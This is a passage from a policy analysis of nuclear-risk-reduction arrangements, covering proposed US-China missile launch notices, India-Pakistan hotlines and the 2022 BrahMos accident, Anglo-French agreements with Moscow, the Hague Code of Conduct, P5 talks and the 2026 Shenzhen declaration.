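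Still, China wants credit for giving notice. Its Defense Ministry presented the July message as proof of "openness and transparency" (Global Times' *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026)), and its diplomats cited the 2024 notice at a 2026 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China's concern for this reputation gives it some reason to give notice regularly.

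### New satellites and faster launches

For decades China planned to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating. It had few means of detecting incoming missiles, and a false alarm would not have led to a launch because commanders intended to wait for explosions. China has since put infrared warning satellites into orbit, and Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping it build a missile-warning system. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military describes preparations to launch on warning. It says the satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds and alert a command center in three or four minutes.

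China has not announced a policy of launch on warning, and having the ability to launch on warning does not oblige its leaders to do so. But if they keep the option, they will have as little time as American and Russian leaders do to judge whether an alarm is real.

American launch notices would then become useful to China. American tests do not threaten Chinese territory, but a Chinese crew using a new satellite system may need a few minutes to be sure of a missile's direction, especially if it was launched from a submarine in the Pacific. Chinese crews also have little experience with their system's errors, much like the Soviet officers who worked with new satellites in 1983.

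Notices about tests would not cover every launch that could be misidentified. If the United States fired its missile interceptors in Alaska at a North Korean missile, their rockets might look like ICBMs in Chinese satellite data. Washington would not have time to give a day's notice and would have to send an immediate message over the hotline.

China has built hundreds of missile silos, and foreign analysts have found their locations in satellite photographs. Because China cannot hide the silos, it protects the missiles in them by being able to launch on warning of an attack, or by making an attacker guess which silos are full. Its mobile missiles and submarines still depend on concealment, so an agreement should require as little information as possible about where they operate.

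The United States has its own reason to offer notices. Until recently, a Chinese false alarm was a problem mainly for China, but it could now lead to a launch against American cities.

### A possible US-Chinese launch agreement

After the July test, the State Department urged China to commit to "a regularised notification arrangement" for all intercontinental-range missile launches and all space launches (Radio Royal's *US accuses China of nuclear proliferation after ballistic missile test in Pacific*). In August, the 41 governments asked in their *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) for at least 24 hours' notice, including the general type of rocket, the launch period, the launch area and the planned direction. China must already give Russia nearly all of this information for the launches their agreement covers, so its main difficulty is with who would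 receive it.

A US-Chinese text could combine the two existing agreements.

| Subject | Possible term | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | Every ICBM and SLBM on an agreed list, in any direction | 1988, with a list added |
| Space rockets | All launches from either country | 2009 |
| Timing | At least 24 hours, valid for four days | 1988 |
| Contents | Date, general type, number of missiles, launch area and impact area | Both, with the number added |
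| Submarines | Only the body of water or part of an ocean | Both |
| Exemptions | Two missile launches a year, only if they stay over the country's own territory | 2009, narrowed |
| Afterwards | Within 48 hours, confirmation or cancellation | 2009, widened |
| Confidentiality | Neither side publishes the notices | 2009 |
| Other countries | Separate warnings to those under the flight path or near the impact area | New |
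| Channel | A standard written form between duty offices | US-Russian centers |
| Duration | Ten years, with 12 months' notice to leave | Both |

The list of missiles would cover tests that a rule based on flight distance would miss. China is only about 5,200 kilometers across, so a missile tested entirely over Chinese territory would not fly the 5,500 kilometers that defines an intercontinental missile. A list would also prevent the kind of argument that Russian officials had among themselves about the Oreshnik.

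Washington might prefer the 2,000-kilometer threshold from the 2009 agreement because it would cover Chinese missiles that can reach the American base on Guam. China would probably refuse because it has many more missiles of this kind than the United States and would have to send most of the notices. The two governments could begin with long-range missiles and return to the threshold later.

The exemptions would be a low-risk concession to China, because a missile that lands in China's western deserts is unlikely to alarm American warning officers for long. A secret launch over the Pacific would be far more dangerous, so the exemptions should not apply there.

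Under these terms, China would have had to send its July notice by 4:01 a.m. Greenwich time on 5 July. The form would have described one submarine missile launched from the South China Sea and given coordinates for the impact area. If China had also announced the Bohai launch, a second message would have canceled it. The Chinese navy would have revealed little that state media did not announce a day later. The main disadvantage for Beijing is that American ships and aircraft would have had a head start, but China would get the same advantage before every American test.

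The agreement would need to define the channel for messages as carefully as their contents. Chinese leaders could approve the message form when they signed the agreement, so that officers would not need permission for each message. The US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center could handle messages on the American side. China would need to name an office that is staffed day and night and can reach its warning crews.

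China could suspend its launch notices during the next dispute over Taiwan, whatever the agreement says. But the United States would detect the suspension at the first unannounced launch, and China would lose American notices just as relations became dangerous. This gives China an incentive to continue the exchange that most defense talks lack.

The United States could start by sending China the notices it already sends Russia, and ask for the same in return, without waiting for a signed agreement. This would take little effort, and the United States could propose it in the dialogue promised at Shenzhen. Xi's statement there left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts in their arsenals. This may mean that China is more willing to talk, though one omission is weak evidence.

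Chinese negotiators would probably ask for a no-first-use pledge like the one Russia gave in 1994. American negotiators would almost certainly refuse, but they could offer to repeat a smaller promise from June 1998, when Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed not to aim strategic nuclear weapons at each other's countries. The two governments could include that promise in the preamble and refer to trust without mentioning nuclear war, as in the 2009 agreement. Like the US-Russian pledge of 1994, the promise would add almost nothing to safety, but it would address China's old complaint that American safety proposals treat it as an enemy.

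## India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan already have a signed agreement to announce missile tests, unlike the United States and China. They also have two hotlines, an agreement on nuclear accidents and a ban on attacking each other's nuclear facilities. In some ways, these measures have faced more difficult conditions than the US-Russian agreements. In March 2022 India fired a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake, and in May 2025 the two countries fought for four days with missiles, drones and artillery.

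### What the two countries adopted and what they changed

| Year | Arrangement | Closest US-Soviet agreement | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Military hotline | Hotline, 1963 | Connects generals, not leaders |
| 1988 | Ban on attacking nuclear facilities | None | Yearly exchange of lists |
| 1991 | Notice of military exercises; rules against airspace violations | Strategic exercises and dangerous activities agreements, 1989 | Covers troop movements as well as exercises |
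| 2004 | Foreign secretaries' hotline | Hotline, 1963 | Connects the top diplomats in each foreign ministry |
| 2005 | Notice of ballistic missile tests | Launch agreement, 1988 | Covers shorter ranges, but only tests; keeps them away from the border |
| 2007 | Notice of nuclear weapon accidents | Accidents agreement, 1971 | No duty to report unidentified objects on warning systems |

The military hotline connects the two armies' directors-general of military operations (DGMOs). Most accounts date it to the aftermath of the 1971 war, though some date it to 1965. Alberque and colleagues could find no written agreement behind it. The prime ministers later had their own temporary lines, but the two governments often ignored or suspended them in a crisis.

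The last three measures in the table grew out of a memorandum that the two governments signed in Lahore in February 1999, less than a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. They promised to negotiate on launch notices, accidents, incidents at sea and better hotlines, a list much like the US-Soviet one. Fighting at Kargil in Kashmir that year and a military standoff in 2001 and 2002 stopped the work. Talks resumed in 2004 and produced the three measures within four years, according to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024). The two countries never concluded an agreement on incidents at sea, but the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that they agreed in 2005 to set up a link between their coast guards.

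The 1988 ban came about because Pakistan had information that India might attack its nuclear installations. The two governments promised not to do anything intended to destroy or damage each other's nuclear facilities, and to exchange lists of the facilities' coordinates every 1 January. They signed the agreement on 31 December 1988 and it took effect on 27 January 1991, according to *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024). They first exchanged lists in 1992.

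Several researchers quoted in the Stimson Center paper think the lists are incomplete, especially for sites connected with nuclear weapons, and some call the exchange largely symbolic. It is also unclear whether the ban covers cyberattacks. The lists still have some value, because a government that bombed a listed site could not claim to have mistaken it for something else.

### The launch agreement of 2005

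During the 2001-2002 standoff, Pakistan tested three types of ballistic missile in quick succession, which alarmed India and several Western governments. India and Pakistan signed an agreement on 3 October 2005, which a minister told the Indian Parliament was aimed at "predictability and transparency of intent".

The *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires each country to announce any test of a surface-to-surface ballistic missile, from land or sea, at least three days before a five-day launch window opens. The countries send these notices through their foreign ministries and high commissions (embassies). Each must also publish warnings for aircraft and ships.

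Unlike the 1988 US-Soviet agreement, the agreement also limits where the tests take place. Launch sites and planned flight paths must be at least 40 kilometers, and impact areas at least 75 kilometers, from the border and from the Line of Control, the military line that divides Kashmir. These limits probably help warning officers more than the notice does, since a ballistic missile that comes within 40 kilometers of either line is either off course or not a test.

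The notice is a short form with the dates of the window and a statement that the test complies with the distance rules. It has no space for coordinates, missile type or number of launches, so officers have to look for the danger areas in the public warnings. A country can also launch several missiles in one window, and Alberque and colleagues point out that this could feed fears of an attack disguised as a test.

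The agreement exempts cruise missiles, air-defense missiles and anti-satellite weapons. India tested two air-defense missiles on the day it was signed. It is less clear whether the agreement covers submarine missiles. Alberque and colleagues read the text as covering them only when they are launched from land or from a surfaced submarine, presumably because a missile fired underwater is not "surface-to-surface". India tested a submarine missile in 2016 without telling Pakistan, which seems to have caused resentment there.

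Each country complains that the other has failed to announce some tests. Officials could settle these complaints at the consultations that the agreement requires at least once a year, but as of 2024 the two governments had not held expert talks on nuclear measures since December 2012.

### The BrahMos accident, minute by minute

The *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, reprinted by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires each side to immediately report any accident "relating to nuclear weapons" that could spread fallout to both countries or create a risk of nuclear war. After such an accident, it must act in a way that reduces the chance of misinterpretation. The agreement names both hotlines as channels for urgent messages.

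On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile it had developed with Russia. The times below come from Pakistan's air force, as reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*.

| Pakistani time | Event | Duties and channels |
|---|---|---|
| By 18:43 | An unarmed BrahMos launches during maintenance in India | No launch notice required: it is a cruise missile, and nobody had planned a test |
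| 18:43:43 | Pakistan detects it 104 km inside India, flying southwest | India must report it only if the accident relates to nuclear weapons; both hotlines are available |
| About 18:45 | It turns northwest, toward Pakistan | The same |
| 18:46:45 | It crosses the border | The same |
| 18:50:29 | It crashes near the town of Mian Channu, 124 km inside Pakistan | The same |
| 10 March | Pakistani officers describe the flight at a press conference | India has still not explained it |
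| 11 March | India admits the launch | Public statement |

Pakistani officers had three minutes between detecting the missile and seeing it cross the border, and they did not know what it carried. Judging by its reported speed, they had only about a minute after it turned toward them.

Whether India had to report the accident depended on the meaning of "relating to nuclear weapons", which the agreement does not define. India could argue that an unarmed missile is not a nuclear weapon. Pakistan could reply that the accident had security implications for it, one of the agreement's tests, and that the BrahMos can carry a nuclear warhead, as a Pakistani official said in DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). India's reading fits the wording better.

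The agreement may not have been in force at the time of the accident. It lasts five years at a time, and both governments must agree to each extension. In 2017, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced an extension to 2022 (*India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement*). That term ended about two weeks before the accident, and it is unclear whether the governments had renewed the agreement.

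After accidentally firing a missile into Pakistan, India could have called on either hotline without being legally required to, but it used neither. Its Defense Ministry waited two days, then blamed a "technical malfunction", called the accident "deeply regrettable" and ordered an inquiry. Pakistan did not fire back. Its Foreign Ministry protested that the missile had endangered passenger flights and civilians, according to the Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*. Pakistani officials could also have used the hotlines to ask what had happened.

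A call from India would probably have come too late to help while the missile was in the air, but even five minutes after the crash, India could have told Pakistani commanders that the launch was a mistake and that no more missiles were coming. Because India stayed silent, some Pakistani leaders still believe the launch was deliberate. The Indian Air Force explained the cause to the Delhi High Court in 2024, but a Pakistani think tank disputed its explanation, EurAsian Times reports.

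The missile hit no one and landed in peacetime, but during a crisis Pakistani commanders might have mistaken it for the start of an attack.

### The fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any role, and on 7 May Indian forces struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir. *Four Days in May* (2025), a Stimson Center paper by the political scientist Christopher Clary, reports that India used cruise missiles against Pakistan and Pakistan used conventionally armed ballistic missiles against India, both for the first time. The 2005 agreement did not require notice of these launches because it covers only missile tests.

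On the morning of 10 May, after India had struck several Pakistani air bases, Pakistan's DGMO tried to reach his Indian counterpart. According to the timeline Indian officials reportedly gave parliament, he called at 9:15 and nobody answered. India said its DGMO was in meetings. Clary thinks New Delhi was more likely deciding what he should say. Shortly after noon, Pakistan repeated the request through its mission in New Delhi. The two generals spoke briefly at 1:15 and agreed on a ceasefire at 3:30.

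By then American officials had done much of the diplomatic work. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had spoken to Pakistan's army chief, who apparently agreed to seek a ceasefire during that call or soon after. An Indian journalist close to the government reported that Rubio passed the offer to India's foreign minister, who insisted that it come through the military hotline. India says the ceasefire was purely bilateral. According to The Independent, both governments accept that the generals settled it by telephone. The hotline therefore gave both sides an accepted way to confirm a ceasefire, but only after their political leaders were ready for one.

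Accounts differ on how much the two armies used the line before then. Officials told The Independent that the DGMOs had not spoken directly since the fighting began. McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts, former officers and former diplomats for *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, and reports that the hotline stayed in use throughout. Both accounts could be right if lower-ranking officers kept using it. Either way, the hotline worked better than in some earlier crises, when the two sides stopped using it because each feared deception.

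The civilian channels contributed less. Shortly before the fighting, Pakistan named its intelligence chief as national security adviser to revive a dormant channel with his Indian counterpart. Pakistani civilian officials said the two were in contact, but the military later denied any direct talks. Clary's chronology of the ceasefire includes no call between the foreign secretaries.

Neither side attacked a facility protected by the 1988 ban, and some of McClafferty's interviewees credit the agreement. It may have helped, but both governments also had good reason to avoid spreading radiation across a shared border. The ban did not prevent the most worrying strike, early on 10 May, when India hit Nur Khan air base near Islamabad. The base is in the same military complex as the Strategic Plans Division, which handles Pakistan's nuclear planning. The division's offices are more than a kilometer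 from the base, and former Indian officers said the strike was not aimed at nuclear facilities, but Pakistani commanders could still have read it as a sign that India could destroy their nuclear command.

That morning Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. Three hours later the defense minister said no meeting was scheduled.

Alberque and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that India and Pakistan were still exchanging their yearly lists after the fighting, which would make the January 2026 exchange the 35th. It is harder to tell whether the two governments still send each other launch notices, because they keep the notices confidential.

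### How the case differs from the US-Russian one

A ballistic missile fired 300 kilometers takes roughly four or five minutes to arrive, compared with half an hour for an ICBM flying between Russia and the United States. That is too little time to resolve an alarm by telephone. Hotlines between India and Pakistan are therefore most useful before anyone fires and in the minutes after a missile lands, when commanders are deciding how to respond.

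India and Pakistan also fight each other directly, whereas American and Soviet planners mostly worried about a false alarm in peacetime or a clash between allies. Indian and Pakistani forces shell each other across a disputed line, and each crisis since 2016 has gone further than the last. One interviewee in McClafferty's study expected the next confrontation to start where the last one stopped. The launch agreement at least handles the territorial dispute sensibly, by applying the same distances to the border and the Line of Control without specifying who owns Kashmir.

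Outsiders also matter more. Both governments have repeatedly let Washington carry messages during crises, which may have reduced the pressure to build better channels of their own. Relying on Washington this way is risky. On 8 May 2025 Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business", and he telephoned India's prime minister only the next day, after new intelligence had alarmed American officials.

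### Risk reduction centers and cruise missile notices

The Stimson Center paper proposes that India and Pakistan set up their own versions of the US and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Gottemoeller and Zhukov also see the centers as a model for the region. They say such a channel needs somebody to pick up the message and quickly pass it to the right agencies.

A center would have met the first condition at 9:15 on 10 May 2025. It probably would not have brought an earlier ceasefire if New Delhi had not yet decided on one. It might have made more difference in 2022 if the two governments had already approved a standard form for reporting accidents. An Indian duty officer could then have reported at once that India had launched one unarmed missile by mistake and that no others would follow.

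An encrypted link would also help officers tell real messages from forged ones. During the 2025 fighting, fake videos showed Indian officials apologizing and Pakistani leaders admitting defeat.

The main practical objection is that the centers would have little to do. The American and Russian offices kept their skills up by handling thousands of treaty notices, while India and Pakistan exchange only one list a year and a notice for each ballistic missile test. The two governments could start with a small desk in each capital, send launch notices through these desks instead of the embassies, and test the link every day.

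The same paper argues that notice of cruise missile tests would have left Pakistan better prepared for the BrahMos. That seems wrong, because India was doing maintenance and had no test to announce. A better reason for such notices is that cruise missiles can change course in flight, so one could stray over the border during a real test. The two governments could add cruise missiles to the 2005 agreement and apply the same distance rules.

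Changing the accident agreement would do more to prevent a repeat of 2022. The change would require each side to report any missile it launched by mistake that might cross the border, whatever the missile carried. This would remove the argument over what counts as a nuclear accident. The agreement could also renew automatically, as the 2005 one does, so that it would not lapse because officials had stopped talking.

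### China and India

India also has a nuclear-armed rival to the north, China. The two countries have agreed on rules for their troops along the disputed border and have had a hotline since 2010. In 2020 more than 20 soldiers died in clashes along the border, most of them from beatings, falls in steep terrain or freezing. Neither side used firearms in the deadly fighting. The border rules may have helped prevent their use, though they did not stop the fighting.

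India and China have no agreement on missile launches or nuclear accidents, and China sends India no launch notices under any other arrangement. India is therefore entitled to more warning of a missile test by Pakistan, which it fought in 2025, than of one by China.

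## Britain, France, North Korea, Israel and agreements among several states

Nearly all the agreements described so far are between two countries. Britain and France made their own agreements with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The arrangements among larger groups are a voluntary code on missile launches, occasional meetings of the five nuclear-weapon states and, since November 2026, a promise by the American, Chinese and Russian presidents to hold a dialogue. North Korea and Israel take part in none of these.

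### British and French agreements with Moscow

In December 1963, six months after Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline, a member of Parliament asked the British prime minister about extending it to Downing Street. He replied that the American line was reliable and that he could already reach President Johnson directly (Hansard, 1963). Without its own line, Britain would have had to rely on Washington to speak to Moscow in an emergency. France set up a line to Moscow in 1966 and Britain followed in 1967, according to Alberque and colleagues.

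Britain's line to Moscow began as a teleprinter link, like the American one. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Improvement of the Direct Communications Link* (1987) contains the agreement that replaced it with an encrypted fax. In 1992 the two governments added a telephone line, although American officials had thought direct speech too risky in 1963. Under the terms in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Establishment of Direct Secure Telephone Links* (1993), each country supplied the encryption for one of two circuits and gave the other full design information, so neither had to rely on equipment it could not examine. The leaders had to talk without encryption until the equipment was ready.

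A 2011 agreement, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Organisation of the Direct Encrypted Communications System* (2011), replaced all three earlier ones. It covers ordinary contacts as well as crises, and either side can end it with six months' notice. It also calls for new equipment every five years, so the next replacement would be due in 2026. It is unclear whether the two governments have kept to that schedule since Russia invaded Ukraine.

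In December 2024, Russia's ambassador in London told an interviewer that the line between the Kremlin and Downing Street was working but that there was "nothing to discuss" (TASS). He added that contacts through military attachés had ended. Losing those contacts may matter more from day to day, because complaints about close encounters at sea usually go through attachés. Senior officials can still telephone each other. Parallel Parliament's *Russia* (2022) reproduces a British minister's statement that the defense secretary and the head of the armed forces had spoken to their Russian counterparts about avoiding miscalculation.

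Britain and France also have accident agreements with Moscow. The French one, reprinted in *Agreement on Prevention of Accidental or Unauthorized Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1977), consists of identical letters that the two foreign ministers exchanged on 16 July 1976. In November 1976 the British government told a member of Parliament that it was still considering whether to propose something similar (Hansard (1976)). Britain signed an agreement in October 1977. In 1984 a defense minister said that the hotline could be used to send a message about any event that might be misinterpreted, and that the accident agreement "further clarified" the arrangements with Moscow (Hansard (1984)).

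| | United States | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline with Moscow | 1963 | 1967 | 1966 |
| Accident agreement | 1971 | 1977 | 1976 |
| Does the accident agreement require notice of missile launches? | Yes, if they go beyond national territory toward the other country | No | No |
| Separate launch agreement | 1988 | None | None |
| Risk reduction center linked to Moscow | Yes | No | No |

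The 2011 agreement ended the earlier British hotline agreements by name but not the 1977 accident agreement, so the 1977 agreement is probably still in force. Less is known about the French arrangements, and it is unclear whether the 1966 line still works as a separate channel.

France might have joined the 1971 US-Soviet accident agreement instead of making its own. Sonnenfeldt (1972), in *French Interest in Adhering to US-Soviet Accident Agreement*, reminded Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, that Washington had kept the text "deliberately and carefully bilateral". Soviet negotiators had tried to word it so that other countries could join. The Americans suspected a plan to isolate China, which was unlikely to sign. They also thought that an agreement among allies should not be identical to one between adversaries. Kissinger told the American ambassador in Paris that France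 was free to negotiate with Moscow on its own. Washington now wants China to join such arrangements, so concern about isolating China is now a reason to let other countries sign.

### North Korea and Israel

The only North Korean hotline on Alberque and colleagues' list is the 1971 line with South Korea. North Korea stopped answering the South's calls in April 2023. It has no leaders' hotline with the United States. American officials can pass messages through North Korea's mission to the United Nations in New York or a telephone line at Panmunjom, on the border between the two Koreas, but neither route is suitable for an alarm that lasts ten minutes.

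North Korea fired more than 25 ballistic missiles between January and late May 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the 25th Annual Regular Meeting* (2026), so there is a clear need for launch notices. They would protect people under the flight path, and a government can want to know when a launch will happen without approving of it. Still, a government that negotiated a notification agreement would seem to accept tests it considers illegal, because the UN Security Council has banned them. In 2023 and 2024 North Korea warned Japan's coast guard before satellite launches, which it wanted to present as civilian. Asking it to extend that practice to missile tests would be a smaller step than a treaty.

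Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. It could not sign an accident agreement like the 1971 US-Soviet one without admitting that it has them. A public fail-safe review or a seat at a meeting of nuclear-armed states would raise the same difficulty. Israel's neighbors would also object to any status the seat implied.

Israel's policy allows arrangements that do not mention nuclear weapons. In 2015 Israel and Russia set up a communication line to keep their aircraft apart over Syria. Israel could also give notice of space launches and missile tests, since such notices describe a rocket and its path but not its warhead. An annual statement of its missile policy would be harder to write, because Israel says little in public about its long-range missiles.

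### The Hague Code of Conduct

The closest thing to a worldwide notification system is the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, which dates from November 2002. It grew out of an export-control group that seven large Western economies had founded in 1987 to slow the spread of missile technology. The controls did not stop North Korea, whose 1998 test of a long-range Taepodong missile prompted the group to look for something broader. Critics said the group was exclusive and protected Western advantages, so its members opened the new code to every UN member.

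Alberque and colleagues describe a rival plan, the Global Control System, which Russia proposed in June 1999. It included launch notices, security guarantees for members and an international center to detect launches. Russia offered it partly as an alternative to American missile defenses. The center would have independently checked whether countries report their launches, which the Code does not do, but the plan also required agreement on guarantees and missile defense. The United States meanwhile kept the Code narrow, and VCDNP's *Workshop Highlights the Evolving Role of HCoC for Global Security* (2026) reports that it still does not cover cruise missiles and drones.

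Members make two main promises. Each year they describe their ballistic missile and space rocket programs and list the previous year's launches. Before a launch, they send a notice with the general type of rocket, the planned period, the launch area and the direction. Governments post these documents on an online platform that Austria manages, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of research institutes. Other members can read them, but the public cannot.

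The Code is not a treaty. It has no inspections or penalties and no firm definition of a ballistic missile. It also sets no deadline for notices, so a member could comply by posting one an hour before a launch. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries asked for 24 hours' notice, which is more than the Code requires of its own members.

#### How many members?

Alberque and colleagues give the number of members of the Hague Code of Conduct as 145 in one place and 154 in another. The correct figure is almost certainly 145, and 154 appears to transpose the last two digits. NTI's *Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* records that Qatar became the 145th member in March 2024, and an account of the August 2026 statement by the 41 governments still uses that number. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Hague Code of Conduct* gives 144 as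 of February 2020, but NTI dates the 144th accession to August 2023, so the center seems to have updated the number but not the date.

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states belong to the Code, including India, which had not yet joined in 2010. The other four, China, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, remain outside it, as do Iran, Egypt and Syria.

#### The Russian suspension and the American notices

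Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008. It complained that many members "chronically" ignored their duties, that about half failed to submit annual declarations and that the United States was not announcing its missile tests. The United States was indeed withholding its notices until the joint center in Moscow opened.

In May 2010 the United States told the other 129 members that it would begin giving notice of launches. According to a confidential note obtained by the Associated Press, whose story appeared in Arab News, it would announce commercial and NASA space launches and "the majority" of ICBM and SLBM launches. The note did not specify which missiles would be left out. Diplomats said that Washington had already announced the launch of the space shuttle *Atlantis* on 14 May, but Alberque and colleagues date the first notices to June. The diplomats expected Russia to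 resume giving notice. Because the notices are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how fully either country now complies.

Figures from the American risk reduction center, published by Gottemoeller and Zhukov, give a partial view.

| Year | Hague Code notices received | Hague Code notices sent |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 0 | 46 |
| 2018 | 0 | 48 |
| 2019 | 13 | 31 |
| 2020 | 61 | 70 |
| 2021 | 69 | 63 |
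| 2022 | 66 | 114 |

Other members launched rockets in 2017 and 2018, so the zeros probably mean that their notices reached Washington by another route. The later figures show that at least some countries use the system regularly. Members met in Vienna for the 25th time in May 2026, when Jordan took over the chair from Uruguay (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Jordan takes over the Chairmanship of the HCoC* (2026)). The European Union used the meeting to condemn Russia's missile attacks on Ukraine but did not accuse Russia of failing to send notices. Such a failure would be hard to prove without a deadline or clear definitions.

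### Meetings of the five nuclear-weapon states

The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France meet in a forum usually called the P5 process. The Arms Control Association describes it as informal, infrequent talks since 2010 among senior nuclear officials, with only technical experts attending at times. The heads of government have never met in this format.

The leaders of Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States issued a joint statement on 3 January 2022 affirming that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", the formula that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had adopted in 1985. They also reaffirmed their earlier promises not to target one another and their national measures against unauthorized or unintended use. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later and its leaders began making veiled nuclear threats, so the statement evidently did not restrain them.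 It might still help to prevent accidents, because the national safeguards it mentions serve each country's own interests, but nobody outside the five governments can check what each has done to maintain or improve its safeguards.

Later that year the five submitted a joint paper to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Gottemoeller and Zhukov quote its aim of reducing "misperception, miscommunication, and miscalculation". In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, proposed that all five notify each other of missile launches, but no such agreement has followed.

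Britain held the chair in March 2026, according to British Pugwash (2026), part of an international movement of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons. France had taken over by late April, when its foreign minister set out the year's agenda: reducing strategic risks, halting production of material for bombs, bringing the nuclear test ban treaty into force and starting talks on strategic stability. The NPT conference that spring ended without an agreed document. According to a second British Pugwash (2026) summary, speakers at a parliamentary meeting in June nevertheless saw wider agreement on risk reduction and support for talks among the five.

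Officials from the five governments met in New York in the week of 5 October, but none of the governments has described what they discussed. American, British and French diplomats had proposed talks on monitoring nuclear tests. On 8 October, however, Christopher Yeaw of the State Department publicly repeated accusations that China and Russia had tested in secret. Diplomats called his presentation "confrontational".

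Shah (2026), in *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, warns against expecting treaties from the forum, describing it as "a consultative forum, not a negotiating body". China objects more broadly that the five countries' forces and circumstances differ too much for any measure to suit them all, according to a policy statement reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). This objection is persuasive for alert levels, since removing warheads from missiles would be a greater sacrifice for Russia than for China. It is much less persuasive for launch notices, which China and Russia have exchanged since 2010 despite having very different arsenals.

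### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Presidents Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and issued a four-point declaration, which Xinhua published in full. Only the fourth point deals with nuclear weapons. In it the presidents reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The opening paragraph adds a general commitment to "strategic stability". The other points concern United Nations reform, supplies of refined petroleum products and the International Criminal Court.

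The declaration does not specify the dialogue's participants, start date or topics. It sets no limits on weapons and does not mention hotlines, launch notices, alert levels or AI, although Reuters reported that Trump and Xi agreed in general terms that guardrails for AI were good. Unlike the January 2022 statement, it does not include Britain and France or make promises about targeting and national safeguards, but it adds a plain commitment to talk.

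Trump rated the meeting 12 on a scale of zero to ten and said the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons. Putin said the discussion had been more open than any of the leaders expected. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, announced that working-level coordination would continue, which is the closest any of the three governments has come to naming a next step.

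Critics thought the summit achieved too little or objected to its participants. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but said, "We need much more than rhetoric." Charles Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the summit "a historic embarrassment". Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, was more struck by the attack on international courts, and concluded that Putin had gained credibility and Trump a photo opportunity.

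Kimball's criticism is the most relevant to nuclear risk, and it is supported by the failure of earlier American talks with both Moscow and Beijing to last. Beijing's terms may also have changed less than Xi suggested when he left out the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts. Trump told Fox News that morning that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China halted its buildup (Arms Control Association). If Trump reported this accurately, China has not dropped the demand. A dialogue on notices and hotlines could still go ahead, because it would not require either side to settle the number of weapons.

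### Separate links, a shared network or a joint pledge

Countries that want to warn one another can set up a separate link for each pair, join a shared network or make a common promise and leave the delivery to each government. The number of separate links grows quickly:

links needed = number of countries × (number of countries − 1) ÷ 2

Connecting every pair of countries takes 10 links for five countries (5 × 4 ÷ 2) and 36 for nine (9 × 8 ÷ 2). Many of these links already exist. The next table shows the number of hotlines in Alberque and colleagues' list, which leaves out lines between allies such as Britain and the United States. It also shows how many pairs have promised to notify each other of launches, either in a bilateral agreement or as members of the Hague Code.

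| | Five nuclear-weapon states | All nine nuclear-armed states |
|---|---:|---:|
| Possible pairs | 10 | 36 |
| Pairs with a hotline | 5 | 9 |
| Pairs that have promised launch notices | 7 | 12 |

Counting the missing agreements overstates the gaps among the five NPT nuclear-weapon states. Three of the five missing hotlines would connect allies who already talk constantly, and the other two would connect China with Britain and with France. All three missing promises to give notice of launches involve China, which could make all three by joining the Hague Code of Conduct. Among all nine nuclear-armed states, every missing launch-notice promise involves China, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel.

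Gottemoeller and Zhukov propose a network of risk reduction centers for the five. Officials would begin with briefings on how existing notices work, with Russia and China explaining the format they use with each other. Meanwhile, the five would negotiate an agreement on missile launches so that the centers would have notices to send. Once they were used to exchanging notices, they would build a common technical platform, including a special crisis message that the receiving center would immediately recognize as urgent.

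If France planned to fire an unarmed missile from a submarine off Brittany into the western Atlantic, under today's arrangements it would post a notice on the Code's platform, where American, British and Russian officials could read it. China would have to rely on public hazard warnings unless French diplomats chose to tell it.

| Step | Separate links | Shared network | Joint pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
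| Writing the notice | Four notices, perhaps in different formats | One notice on an agreed form | Whatever French officials think the pledge requires |
| Sending it | One each to Washington, London, Moscow and Beijing | One message to all four centers | Embassies, telephone calls or public warnings |
| Confirming arrival | Four receipts | One screen showing which centers have opened it | None, unless a recipient replies |
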